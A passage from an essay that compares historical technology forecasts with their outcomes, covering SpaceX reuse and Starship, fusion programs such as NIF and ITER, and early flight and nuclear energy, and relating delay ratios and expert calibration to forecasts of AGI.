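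Rivals also assumed a fixed number of launches. Alain Charmeau, who ran ArianeGroup, the maker of the Ariane rockets, told *Der Spiegel* in 2018 that if Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year and then send everybody home. That is correct for a company with ten launches, but SpaceX avoided the problem by becoming its own largest customer. It began launching Starlink, its satellite internet network, in 2019, and Falcon 9 went from seven launches in 2015 to 165 in 2025, about three quarters of them for Starlink. The Shuttle's planners had counted on cheap flights to create demand. SpaceX hoped for this too, but it also created demand itself by building satellites to launch.

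Customers have benefited less from reuse than one might expect from the engineering. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch rose from about $62 million in 2016 to about $70 million in 2024, so SpaceX has kept most of the savings. It has also never recovered a Falcon 9 upper stage, and Musk dropped the idea in 2018. SpaceX therefore achieved only half of its 2011 plan with the Falcon 9, and did so late.

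The episode counts against the complaint that people doubt only the timing of advances in rockets but doubt whether AGI is possible at all. SpaceX's competitors, who knew rockets well, told it that cheap reuse was a dream or would not pay, and some of them still thought so after the first landings. No other company landed the booster of an orbital rocket until Blue Origin did in November 2025.

### What Musk and NASA promised for Starship

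Starship is SpaceX's attempt at a fully reusable rocket. It has a booster, called Super Heavy, and a 52-meter-tall upper stage, called the ship. Neither has landing legs, so the design uses two giant mechanical arms on the launch tower to catch each one in the air.

In the table, a promise for a given year is due at the end of that year, and lower bounds are as of 5 December 2026.

| Made | By | Promise | What happened | Delay ratio |
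|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk | Cargo ships land on Mars in 2022 | None has left for Mars | At least 1.7 |
| September 2017 | Musk | People fly to Mars in 2024 | Not yet | At least 1.2 |
| September 2018 | Musk | A Japanese businessman flies around the Moon in 2023 | The customer canceled in June 2024 | At least 1.5 |
| September 2019 | Musk | Orbit in under six months | 28 September 2026 | 14 |
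| April 2021 | NASA and SpaceX | Astronauts land on the Moon in 2024 | NASA now aims for 2028 | At least 1.5 |
| April 2024 | NASA | One ship refuels another in orbit in 2025 | Not yet attempted | At least 1.5 |
| August 2026 | Musk | An attempt to catch the ship at the end of the month | First attempt, and first catch, 14 November 2026 | About 4 |

The ratio of 14 is the worst for any completed project so far, partly because Musk allowed himself only six months. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) recounts that SpaceX also deliberately kept the first 13 flights below orbit, though some came very close. If the March 2024 flight, which reached nearly orbital speed, counts as success, the ratio falls to about 9. The ratios for the Mars promises are much lower only because Musk allowed more time, and they are still rising.

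The 2026 dates slipped too. According to Foust, Musk told investors in early August that SpaceX would try to catch the ship on Flight 14, tentatively scheduled for the end of that month. Later in August he said the catch was a few months away. Flight 14 slipped to mid-September, then to the end of the month, and ended in the Pacific.

Musk has done better when he has given odds. In May 2025 he gave Starship an even chance of leaving for Mars by the end of 2026, which it will not do. In September 2026 he put the chance of catching the ship on Flight 15 at 50–60%, and SpaceX caught it. In October he said that catching both stages on that flight was "more likely than not" (Wall 2026, *SpaceX will attempt 1st-ever double Starship rocket catch on next test launch*), but SpaceX caught only one. One success in three is about what such odds should produce, but three forecasts, two of them about the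 same flight, are far too few to show that he is well calibrated. They do suggest that his dates are targets in the strict sense, not the outcomes he considers most likely.

NASA's dates also show a split between target and estimate. According to RTTNews, the target for the first crewed landing moved from 2024 to 2026, then 2027, and now 2028. Yet in December 2023 NASA had formally scheduled the lander's readiness review for February 2028, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. NASA's policy is normally to choose a date for such schedules that it thinks it has a 70% chance of meeting. In 2025 Payload, a space news outlet, pointed out that NASA still planned to land astronauts in 2027 with a vehicle whose final review was due in 2028. Calculating NASA's delay ratio from the public target would therefore overstate how badly its planners had misjudged the work.

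Artemis III was going to be the first landing of NASA's program to return people to the Moon. In February 2026 NASA made it a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, as *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains. In October officials said that Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that "Artemis III will fly in 2027" may therefore turn out to be right, even though the flight would not include the landing planned at the time.

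### Where Starship stands in December 2026

Starship reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026. One of the ship's six engines shut down during the ascent, and SpaceX's commentator told viewers that the ship would not reach orbit. About ten minutes later, controllers decided that the remaining engines were good enough to get it there. The ship released 26 Starlink satellites and came down early, after less than two orbits.

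Flight 15, launched on 13 November, went better. The ship circled the Earth 14 times in 22.5 hours and released another 26 satellites before the launch tower's arms caught it the next day, as Boyle (2026) described in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. The booster had already come down in the Gulf of Mexico because an alarm in its fuel system diverted it from the tower. SpaceX had caught boosters on Flights 5, 7 and 8, but Smith (2026), in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*, noted that it had not attempted another booster catch since.

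SpaceX has launched Starship on a used booster twice but has not yet launched a used ship. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) notes that it hasn't shown rapid reuse of either. In September Musk expected to refly both stages at the end of the year or, more likely, early in 2027. Only the 2027 date remains, because Flight 16, due in December, will use two new vehicles, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* (Lausson, 2026). Until a ship has flown several times, nobody outside the company can tell whether its heat shield will need as much work as the Shuttle's did. SpaceX is now examining how the shield held up on the ship it caught.

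To fly to the Moon or Mars, Starship must also refuel in low orbit, because it arrives there with its tanks nearly empty. Other Starships must bring up propellant and pump it across. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) traces refuelling in orbit back to 1978, when the Soviet cargo craft Progress 1 supplied the Salyut 6 space station. Progress delivered about one tonne of propellant and oxygen. Starship may need hundreds of tonnes of methane and oxygen, extremely cold liquids that boil away if stored too long. SpaceX has moved a few tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside one ship, but never from one ship to another.

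Estimates of how many refuelling flights a Moon landing needs still vary. RTTNews gave more than 11 in March 2026, and Werner (2026), in *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*, gave 22 in November. The day before Werner's article, Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, called the number unknown and described a plan that refuels the ship in two different orbits. Starship's last four flights were about two months apart, and at that pace 22 tanker flights would take more than three and a half years. About 25 months remain until the end of 2028, so a landing by then would require SpaceX to fly nearly twice as often, even if every flight from now on carries propellant.

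Even that is far below Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030. Starship flew four times between January and November 2026. To meet the target, SpaceX would have to multiply Starship's launch rate by nearly seven every year for four years. Falcon 9's rate grew by less than 40% a year on average between 2015 and 2025.

### Late, or never?

Government auditors have consistently treated Starship as late. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general concluded that the lander would not be ready for a landing in June 2027 (quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026) added that it was not yet clear whether the lander could meet the new date of 2028. The inspector general criticized the testing and the plans for keeping crews alive, but NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew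 Safety Risks* never suggests that the vehicle cannot work. Journalists also treated Starship as late when it reached orbit. Foust put "finally" in his headline, and Kluger's *A SpaceX Starship Rocket Officially Reached Orbit. Why That's So Significant* (2026) called the orbit "long-promised".

GAO also made a forecast that can be checked. It had warned in 2021 and 2023 that NASA planned to develop the lander much faster than other spacecraft, although a lander for people is more complex. In November 2023, when NASA was aiming for a landing in December 2025, GAO calculated that it would come in early 2027 if the lander took as long to develop as an average major NASA project. This outside view, based only on how long other projects took, multiplied the remaining time by about 1.5. The resulting date was much closer than NASA's but still too early. If astronauts land at the end of 2028, the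 correct factor will have been about 2.4.

2025 brought more evidence for "never". SpaceX lost three ships in flight that year and a fourth in a ground test. Ships had survived re-entry in 2024, so by June the program seemed to be going backwards. Anyone who judged by the latest results would have given up on the vehicle 17 months before SpaceX caught a ship returning from orbit. The failures had separate causes that engineers could find and fix. For example, they replaced leaking fuel joints on the engines with welded ones. The program also kept passing milestones in order, with a first launch in 2023, a booster catch in 2024, a reused booster in 2025, and orbit and a ship catch in 2026.

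Some individual promises will never be kept. The flight around the Moon listed in the table was canceled because the customer withdrew. In 2017 SpaceX also canceled Red Dragon, a smaller capsule it had planned to land on Mars in 2018.

The dates forecast for Starship's near-term milestones can soon be checked. *NASA's Human Landing System*, a set of slides by Creech, the manager of NASA's lander program, puts both ship-to-ship propellant transfer and an uncrewed landing before the end of 2027. If SpaceX achieves the transfer, the main technical reason for doubting the Moon landing will be gone, and the remaining question will be how often Starship can fly.

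Landing cargo on Mars is further off, and the skeptic's date has so far been more accurate than SpaceX's. In January 2018, when SpaceX was promising cargo on Mars in 2022, Brooks predicted that it would arrive no earlier than 2026 and called even that optimistic. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months. Starship will miss the departure window at the end of 2026, so its first cargo can hardly land before 2029, which gives a delay ratio of at least 2.1.

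## Fusion power: forecasts that depended on money and on what counts as success

SpaceX's dates slipped by years, but predicted dates for fusion power have slipped by decades, which makes fusion the usual example of a technology that never arrives.

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Most projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this reaction needs the lowest temperature. Even so, the fuel must reach roughly 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and would cool at once if it touched a wall. Some machines hold the plasma in a magnetic field, and the leading design among these is the doughnut-shaped tokamak. Others use lasers or electrical pulses to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

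### Three finish lines

"Achieving fusion" can mean at least three things. Scientific breakeven means the fuel releases more energy than the lasers or heaters put into it. Overall gain means the whole machine produces more energy than it consumes. Commercial power means a plant runs reliably and sells electricity at a price customers will pay.

These milestones are far apart. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy out. But the lasers drew 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity, according to *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023). The output exceeded scientific breakeven by about half, but overall gain would have required about 100 times as much fusion energy. A power plant would need even more, because converting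 heat into electricity loses more than half of it.

### Always thirty years away

The joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be appeared in *BusinessWeek* in 1990 (Popik, *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*), and versions of it are older. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested it in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by collecting 45 statements from 1986 to 2022 about how long fusion would take. They estimate that scientists thought fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023.

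Those waits imply arrival in about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date receded by almost 30 years between 1993 and 2013, more than the 20 years the joke implies, and then stopped moving. The data are too weak to treat that halt as good news for fusion. About a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke itself, which Takeda and colleagues counted as forecasts because they reasoned that people who quote it probably agree with it. The straight-line trends they fitted were also not statistically significant.

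Drawing on 60 years in the field, Turchi (2022) gives a different version of the joke in *Fusion power's future*, in which the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on.

### The 1976 plan and its budgets

Some of the missed dates for fusion power had depended on funding. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five alternative programs, called Logics, each with its own budget and date for a demonstration power plant.

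| Program | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until the plant opens, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic V cost the most because it paid for many more machines at once. Among Logics II to IV, however, the slower programs cost slightly more in total because they paid scientists and ran laboratories for longer. They still cost less each year, and Congress votes on yearly budgets.

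The planners worked out Logic III in most detail. In 1980 Congress adopted a similar goal in an act that called for a demonstration plant by 2000. Dean, who had chaired the 1976 planning group, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that President Carter signed the act just as the energy crisis was ending, and that the government never carried it out.

According to the yearly figures in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, the United States spent about $4.6 billion on magnetic fusion between 1978 and 1998, in 1978 dollars, or 30% of what Logic III required. Spending was slightly above Logic II in 1978 and 1979 but below it in every later year. The 1998 budget was a sixth of what Logic III required that year and, after inflation, 45% smaller than the 1976 budget. At the 1998 rate, spending the rest of Logic III's $15.5 billion would have taken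 another century.

### What a conditional forecast commits one to

A conditional forecast gives a date or a probability that applies only if something else happens first. The 1976 plan forecast a plant by 1998 if the government funded Logic III and the experiments went well. The government didn't fund it, so the lack of a plant doesn't refute the forecast. A delay ratio calculated from the 1998 date would be at least 2.2 by now, but it would mostly reflect Congress's funding decisions.

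The failed condition doesn't vindicate the planners either, because nobody knows whether the full budget would have bought a working plant. Anyone who wants to know when fusion will actually arrive must also estimate how likely the money is:

P(plant) = P(money) × P(plant if money) + P(no money) × P(plant if no money)

Suppose, for illustration, that the plan had a 50% chance of producing a plant by 1998 with full funding and a 2% chance without it, and that the chance of full funding was 20%. The overall probability of a plant by 1998 would then be about 12%. A planner who assumed full funding could honestly give 1998 as the median forecast, even though an outsider who didn't assume it could honestly call that date very unlikely.

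Lack of funding can also become an excuse for a missed forecast, so it helps to look at the parts of a plan that were funded. The 1976 plan expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which Congress funded, to start operating in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, a delay ratio of 1.3. Its performance was more disappointing. Congress had expected it to demonstrate scientific breakeven, according to Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. At its best, in 1994, TFTR produced nearly 11 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating. The Joint European Torus (JET), a larger tokamak in England, came closer in 1997, with 16 megawatts from 24. No magnetic machine has reached breakeven yet, so lack of money cannot fully explain why fusion has fallen short of forecasts.

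Slow progress may also have contributed to the lack of money. According to Rowberg, the Energy Department told Congress in the 1980s that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. He thinks the prospect of paying for the program for that long was a major reason Congress shifted it toward basic science.

### The National Ignition Facility

NIF provides a cleaner test because it received its funding. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, built it for $3.5 billion to study the conditions inside a nuclear explosion without setting one off. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a peppercorn-sized capsule and drive the rest inward, squeezing the deuterium and tritium inside. If the center gets hot enough, fusion there heats the surrounding fuel and the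 burn spreads. This is called ignition, and the program defined it as producing at least as much fusion energy as the laser energy put in.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), NNSA and its laboratories planned in June 2005 to finish their ignition campaign by the end of September 2011. In August 2008 they moved the date to September 2012, and the campaign's budget eventually rose from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion. The campaign ended on the revised schedule without ignition. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reported that the results were still a factor of ten short.

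The laser worked well, but the capsules didn't behave as computer simulations had predicted. Crandall (2012) reported in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* that the X-rays pushed the capsule less efficiently than expected and that the fuel was compressing unevenly. The design called for the capsule to implode at 370 kilometers per second, but above 300 its outer material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. An NNSA official told Physics Today that the schedule had relied on the simulations being a good guide.

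The planners knew these problems might arise but underestimated how severe they would be. A group of outside scientists called JASON warned in 2005 that ignition by 2010 was unlikely, and by 2010 GAO could describe both the stray laser light and the instabilities that cause mixing. Several of the ten outside experts who reviewed the campaign in 2012 were also too optimistic. They expected ignition within a few years, but it took ten years. In 2016, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) found NNSA no closer to committing to ignition than it had been in 2012.

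In February 2021 NIF's best shot produced 0.17 megajoules. *Lawson criterion for ignition exceeded in an inertial fusion experiment* (2022) reports that a shot that August produced 1.37 megajoules from 1.92 megajoules of laser light. The yield rose eightfold with nearly the same laser energy because the fuel had begun to heat itself faster than it lost heat. Five attempts to repeat the shot produced less energy, since near this threshold a tiny flaw in a capsule can greatly change the yield. For the next design, the scientists used about 8% more laser energy and made the capsule wall about 7% thicker. The second test of that design, in December 2022, produced more energy than the laser had delivered.

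The delay ratio is 2.8 for the 2005 plan and about 3.5 for the 2008 plan. The August 2021 experiment met several scientific definitions of ignition but not the program's own. Counting it as success would lower the ratios to 2.6 and 3.1. The 2008 plan did worse because it added only one year to a schedule that was eleven years too short.

The last forecast was much better. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) describes a statistical model that combined simulations with the results of earlier shots. Before the December shot, the model predicted an average yield of about 2.5 megajoules and, for the first time, gave breakeven a significant probability. By then the team could use a decade of failures to judge how far to trust simulations.

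NIF has since improved on its record, producing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light in April 2025. That is still only 2% to 3% of the electricity the lasers use. The lasers are an old and inefficient design, but a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, and NIF fires about once a day.

### ITER

ITER is a tokamak under construction in southern France, and its members include the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, which would be far beyond breakeven, but it has no equipment to generate electricity. The idea came from a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The partners failed to start building in the 1990s, mostly for financial reasons according to Dean, and signed the agreement to build it in November 2006.

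The usual milestone is first plasma, when the machine first holds a plasma. The last column assumes ITER keeps to its current date of 2034.

| Made | First plasma | Main reasons given for the new date | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | (first date) | 2.8 |
| 2010 | November 2019 | A review had added parts to the design | 2.6 |
| 2011 | November 2020 | An earthquake damaged Japanese facilities for the magnets | 2.6 |
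| 2016 | December 2025 | Late components, slow decisions and an unrealistic earlier schedule | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | The pandemic, faulty components, a regulator's halt to assembly and a new wall material | Not yet known |

The earthquake and the pandemic, which were outside ITER's control, account for only part of its 18-year delay. Much of the rest came from making enormous, unprecedented parts in many countries and fitting them together. For example, surfaces to be welded didn't match, and corrosion cracked cooling pipes.

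The slip in first plasma also overstates the latest delay. The 2016 plan called for a brief test of an incomplete machine in 2025, followed by years of further assembly. The 2024 plan drops that test and starts with a more complete machine. The project's scientific purpose depends on using deuterium and tritium, and the date for that moved only from 2035 to 2039. If ITER meets the new date, the 2016 forecast for that milestone will have a ratio of about 1.2.

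### Private companies

Private companies have promised to beat ITER with smaller machines. The dates they have given are all targets, and most came from companies that were raising money.

| Made | By | Target | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Lockheed Martin | A prototype reactor within five years | Lockheed dropped the project | At least 2.4 |
| September 2021 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Scientific breakeven by 2025 | Not yet | At least 1.2 |
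| November 2021 | Helion | More electricity out than in during 2024 | Not yet | At least 1.6 |
| August 2023 | General Fusion | 100 million degrees by 2025 | About 12 million degrees, October 2026 | At least 1.3 |

General Fusion announced that reaching 12 million degrees was a "world first", according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). Tokamaks passed 100 million degrees decades ago, but the company hopes its method, which squeezes plasma mechanically, will be cheaper.

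The distance from breakeven is easier to see in neutron counts, because each deuterium-tritium reaction releases one neutron. In August 2026 the company Fuse reported 1.27 trillion neutrons from a single shot, which it called the highest yield of any fusion company (Proctor 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). NIF's shot in December 2022 produced about 880,000 times as many. If both used the same reaction, Fuse's shot released less than four joules of fusion energy. This comparison is somewhat unfair to companies that are still building large machines, because their output may rise from almost nothing to a great deal once those machines are switched on.

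The deadlines for the boldest promises have not yet arrived. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth plans a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Pacific Fusion aims by 2030 to produce more fusion energy in a shot than its machine stores to fire it. It broke ground on its Albuquerque research campus only in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026).

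### Would extending the curve have worked?

In 1995 a presidential review panel noted that the fusion power produced in experiments had risen 100-millionfold in 20 years, and said that reaching ignition needed only "a rather modest further extension of this progress" (AIP). Power had doubled every nine months on average, and TFTR had just produced nearly 11 megawatts, so anyone extending the curve would have expected 1,000 megawatts by about 2000.

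Instead, the record for magnetic machines reached 16 megawatts at JET in 1997 and has not risen since. Each large gain had required a bigger machine, and governments stopped building bigger ones until ITER. The panel had made its forecast conditional on funding, but someone who looked only at the curve would have missed that. Forecasts that extrapolate AI progress have a similar condition if that progress depends on companies spending ever more on computing power.

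NIF kept its funding, but extrapolating from its progress would have given very different forecasts at different times. The 2010–2012 campaign improved results about a hundredfold in two years and ended a factor of ten short of ignition. At that pace, ignition would have come within about another year, but it took ten years.

Someone who extrapolated again in February 2021 would have made the opposite mistake and predicted breakeven too late. NIF's fusion output was then 9% of the laser energy. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues put the total improvement between 2011 and December 2022 at about a thousandfold, while a chart by the Livermore physicist Hurricane shows about 5,000-fold. Using these figures to estimate the 2011 output, then projecting forward at the average growth rate from 2011 to February 2021, gives breakeven between early 2025 and late 2026. NIF reached it in 2022 because, once the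 fuel began to heat itself, small improvements in the implosion produced large increases in energy.

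## Powered flight and nuclear energy: experts who expected too long a wait

NIF reached breakeven sooner than its record up to early 2021 suggested. Powered flight and nuclear energy are more famous cases of early arrival, because experts dismissed both only a few years before somebody achieved them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used both cases in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and the philosopher Toby Ord, who also writes about AI risk, used them in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival.

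Ord accepts that the doubts of eminent scientists are a reason to be skeptical of a technology, but he would not "bet our lives against it" on their word. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that AGI will arrive without any warning that everyone accepts. He points out that Enrico Fermi knew how to build the first nuclear reactor three months before he built it, while people outside the project probably still felt it was fifty years away.

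In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, examined these cases. He largely agreed with both writers' conclusions but thought the cases supported them less clearly than the writers implied.

### Flight: a private remark and a newspaper joke

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina. It flew as far as 389 feet, which they believed was a record, but its wings produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur was so discouraged that he told his brother human flight was a long way off.

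All the circulating versions of this remark are later recollections, and they differ. The one with the clearest date comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed that he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". In another account, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". The two accounts are compatible, since Wilbur was 34 and Orville had just turned 30 when Wilbur made the remark. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time magazine has repeated that version as fact.

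The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, about 2.3 years after the remark. If Wilbur meant fifty years, his delay ratio was about 0.05.

He may not have meant the fifty-year remark. Only weeks later, on 18 September 1901, he told engineers in Chicago in his lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that wings and engines were already good enough and that the unsolved problem was how to balance and steer. Once somebody solved that, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived" (quoted in *The Wright Brothers*). He gave no date, but he would hardly have called all the other difficulties minor if he had expected to wait fifty years.

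The newspaper forecast is easier to trace. On 7 October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River at launch. Two days later the *New York Times* mocked him in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might achieve flight in "from one million to ten million years", provided they could also change the strength of materials relative to their weight. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

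The editorial shows what an educated newspaper reader might have found funny in 1903, but its anonymous writer was not an expert and was hardly making a serious estimate. Still, many people did think flight was impossible. Wilbur recalled in a deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility".

### Nuclear energy: Rutherford's "moonshine" and Fermi's ten percent

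Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. His most famous phrase comes from reporters' summaries. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed "A. F.", he warned those who looked to atomic transmutation for power that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". A cable in the Otago Daily Times article *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reports that he said experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, which sounds more like a judgment of the results so far. Neither report gives a date for atomic power or contains the word "never".

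Rutherford was right about the methods physicists were using. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described splitting lithium with protons of up to 700,000 electronvolts. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 25 times the proton's energy, so the process would produce net energy if more than one proton in 25 split a nucleus, but fewer than one in a million did. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and most protons lose their energy before they get close enough to react.

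Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech and thought of a way around this. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, it could start a chain reaction, in which the reactions multiply without any further supply of particles.

Ord writes that Szilard had the idea "the very next morning", but concedes in a footnote that historians dispute the exact timing and how much he had worked out. Szilard did not know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find evidence that uranium splits until December 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942 at half a watt, and no reactor produced useful electricity until December 1951. Rutherford was talking about sources of power, so the fairest measure of his error is the 18 years until that electricity was produced,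 rather than the one night before Szilard's idea.

Fermi's doubt dates from early 1939, soon after news of the discovery of fission reached New York. According to Szilard's recollections, recorded about twenty years later, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

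| Forecast | Wait it implied | Actual wait | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901 | 50 years | 2.3 years | 0.05 |
| *New York Times*, October 1903 | At least a million years | 69 days | Almost zero |
| Rutherford, September 1933 | None given | 9 years to a reactor, 18 to useful electricity | None |
| Fermi, early 1939 | None given, but a 10% chance that it was possible | Just under 4 years | None |

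Only Wilbur's remark gives a delay ratio worth calculating, and he made it in private.

### Aird's criticisms and the replies

Aird doubts that Wilbur's remark was a forecast. Wilbur may have invented or embellished the story, since it makes his achievement more impressive, or he may have been venting frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, to his brother, during years of work on the problem, so it is weak evidence of how far to trust experts' public predictions. The Chicago lecture supports this criticism.

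A commenter replied that Aird was only speculating and had no evidence against the usual reading. Another objected that people can always find a reason why a failed prediction was not serious. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to those who expect AGI soon. Anyone who excuses Musk's missed dates because they were only targets should also excuse Wilbur's remark if it was only an expression of frustration.

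Aird argues that Fermi's estimate of 10% may have been reasonable. One in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster considers 10% likely will happen, and this may have been one of them. To know whether Fermi was well calibrated, we would need many more of his predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Aird thinks the episode mainly shows how badly words communicate probabilities, since most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%.

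One reply was that a badly worded forecast misleads people as much as a wrong one. If experts who privately think AGI has a 10% chance feel pressure to call it remote, listening to them won't tell anyone whether it is close. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did, but this works only if the expert is willing to give one.

The same commenter argued that the exact number matters little. Four years before he ran a reactor, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so most of the information needed to settle the question was not yet available to him. This is the strongest point in the exchange, and it holds whether or not Fermi was well calibrated. It also weakens the case for confident predictions that a technology will arrive soon, because a forecaster without the decisive information can be wrong in either direction.

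Ord says in his footnote that Rutherford's confident pessimism annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed. Aird thought this made Rutherford's error less surprising, because the timing was no longer a coincidence. Aird also discussed a suggestion, which Ord attributes to a 2011 paper by Jenkins, that Rutherford knew better and was trying to hide a potential weapon. If so, the speech would be poor evidence about what experts believe, though it would still be a reason to distrust what they say about dangerous technologies.

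A commenter replied that expert forecasts look worse if they can backfire. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the idea that refuted it, which shows how unpredictable technology is. If dismissals regularly provoked people to prove them wrong, the greatest dangers would come from the technologies that experts dismissed most firmly. Aird conceded part of this, but expected any such effect to be small compared with random error and experts' weak tendency to be right.

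Rutherford's remark had a limited effect. It may have led Szilard to the idea of a chain reaction sooner, but it had nothing to do with Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, without which the idea was useless. The remark probably mattered after the discovery, because Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and saw at once what the discovery meant.

### Why famous mistakes are a biased sample

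Aird's most general objection is to how people choose the examples. Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also cites the Fermi story, all wanted to show that experts can be badly wrong, and people remember predictions that failed spectacularly. If experts had called 1,000 technologies remote and been right 99% of the time, there would still be about ten failures, more than enough to supply all the famous anecdotes. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would produce such examples. If ten of them each correctly gave an unrelated event a 10% chance, the probability that at least one of the events would happen is about 65%.

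The anecdotes about flight leave out the forecasts that were too optimistic. The day before the *Times* editorial appeared, Nikola Tesla (1903) wrote that Langley understood flight better than anyone alive, that his success "does not depend on chance", and that he should get the money to finish at once. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article of the time, also defended him against the newspapers. Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December, and the government withdrew its support. Someone collecting overly optimistic forecasts could therefore cite Tesla's letter, which was about the same machine as the editorial.

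The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best reply to this objection. Hand-picked examples are still informative if there were few to pick from. If only about 100 technologies have been as important as airplanes and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies do. Aird thought this was a good point because AGI would be as important. But 2% is only a minimum, and a confident skeptic could accept a figure that low.

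### What the builders knew

Both inventions looked remote until somebody made the right measurements, and then the builders' expectations changed quickly.

The Wrights had calculated the lift of their 1901 glider with the standard formula:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the airspeed in miles per hour. C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is a constant in use since the eighteenth century. Engineers generally set k at 0.005, but the Wrights found that it was about 0.0033, so the usual value overstated lift by about 50%. The rest of the shortfall came mainly from applying published values of C to wings of a different shape.

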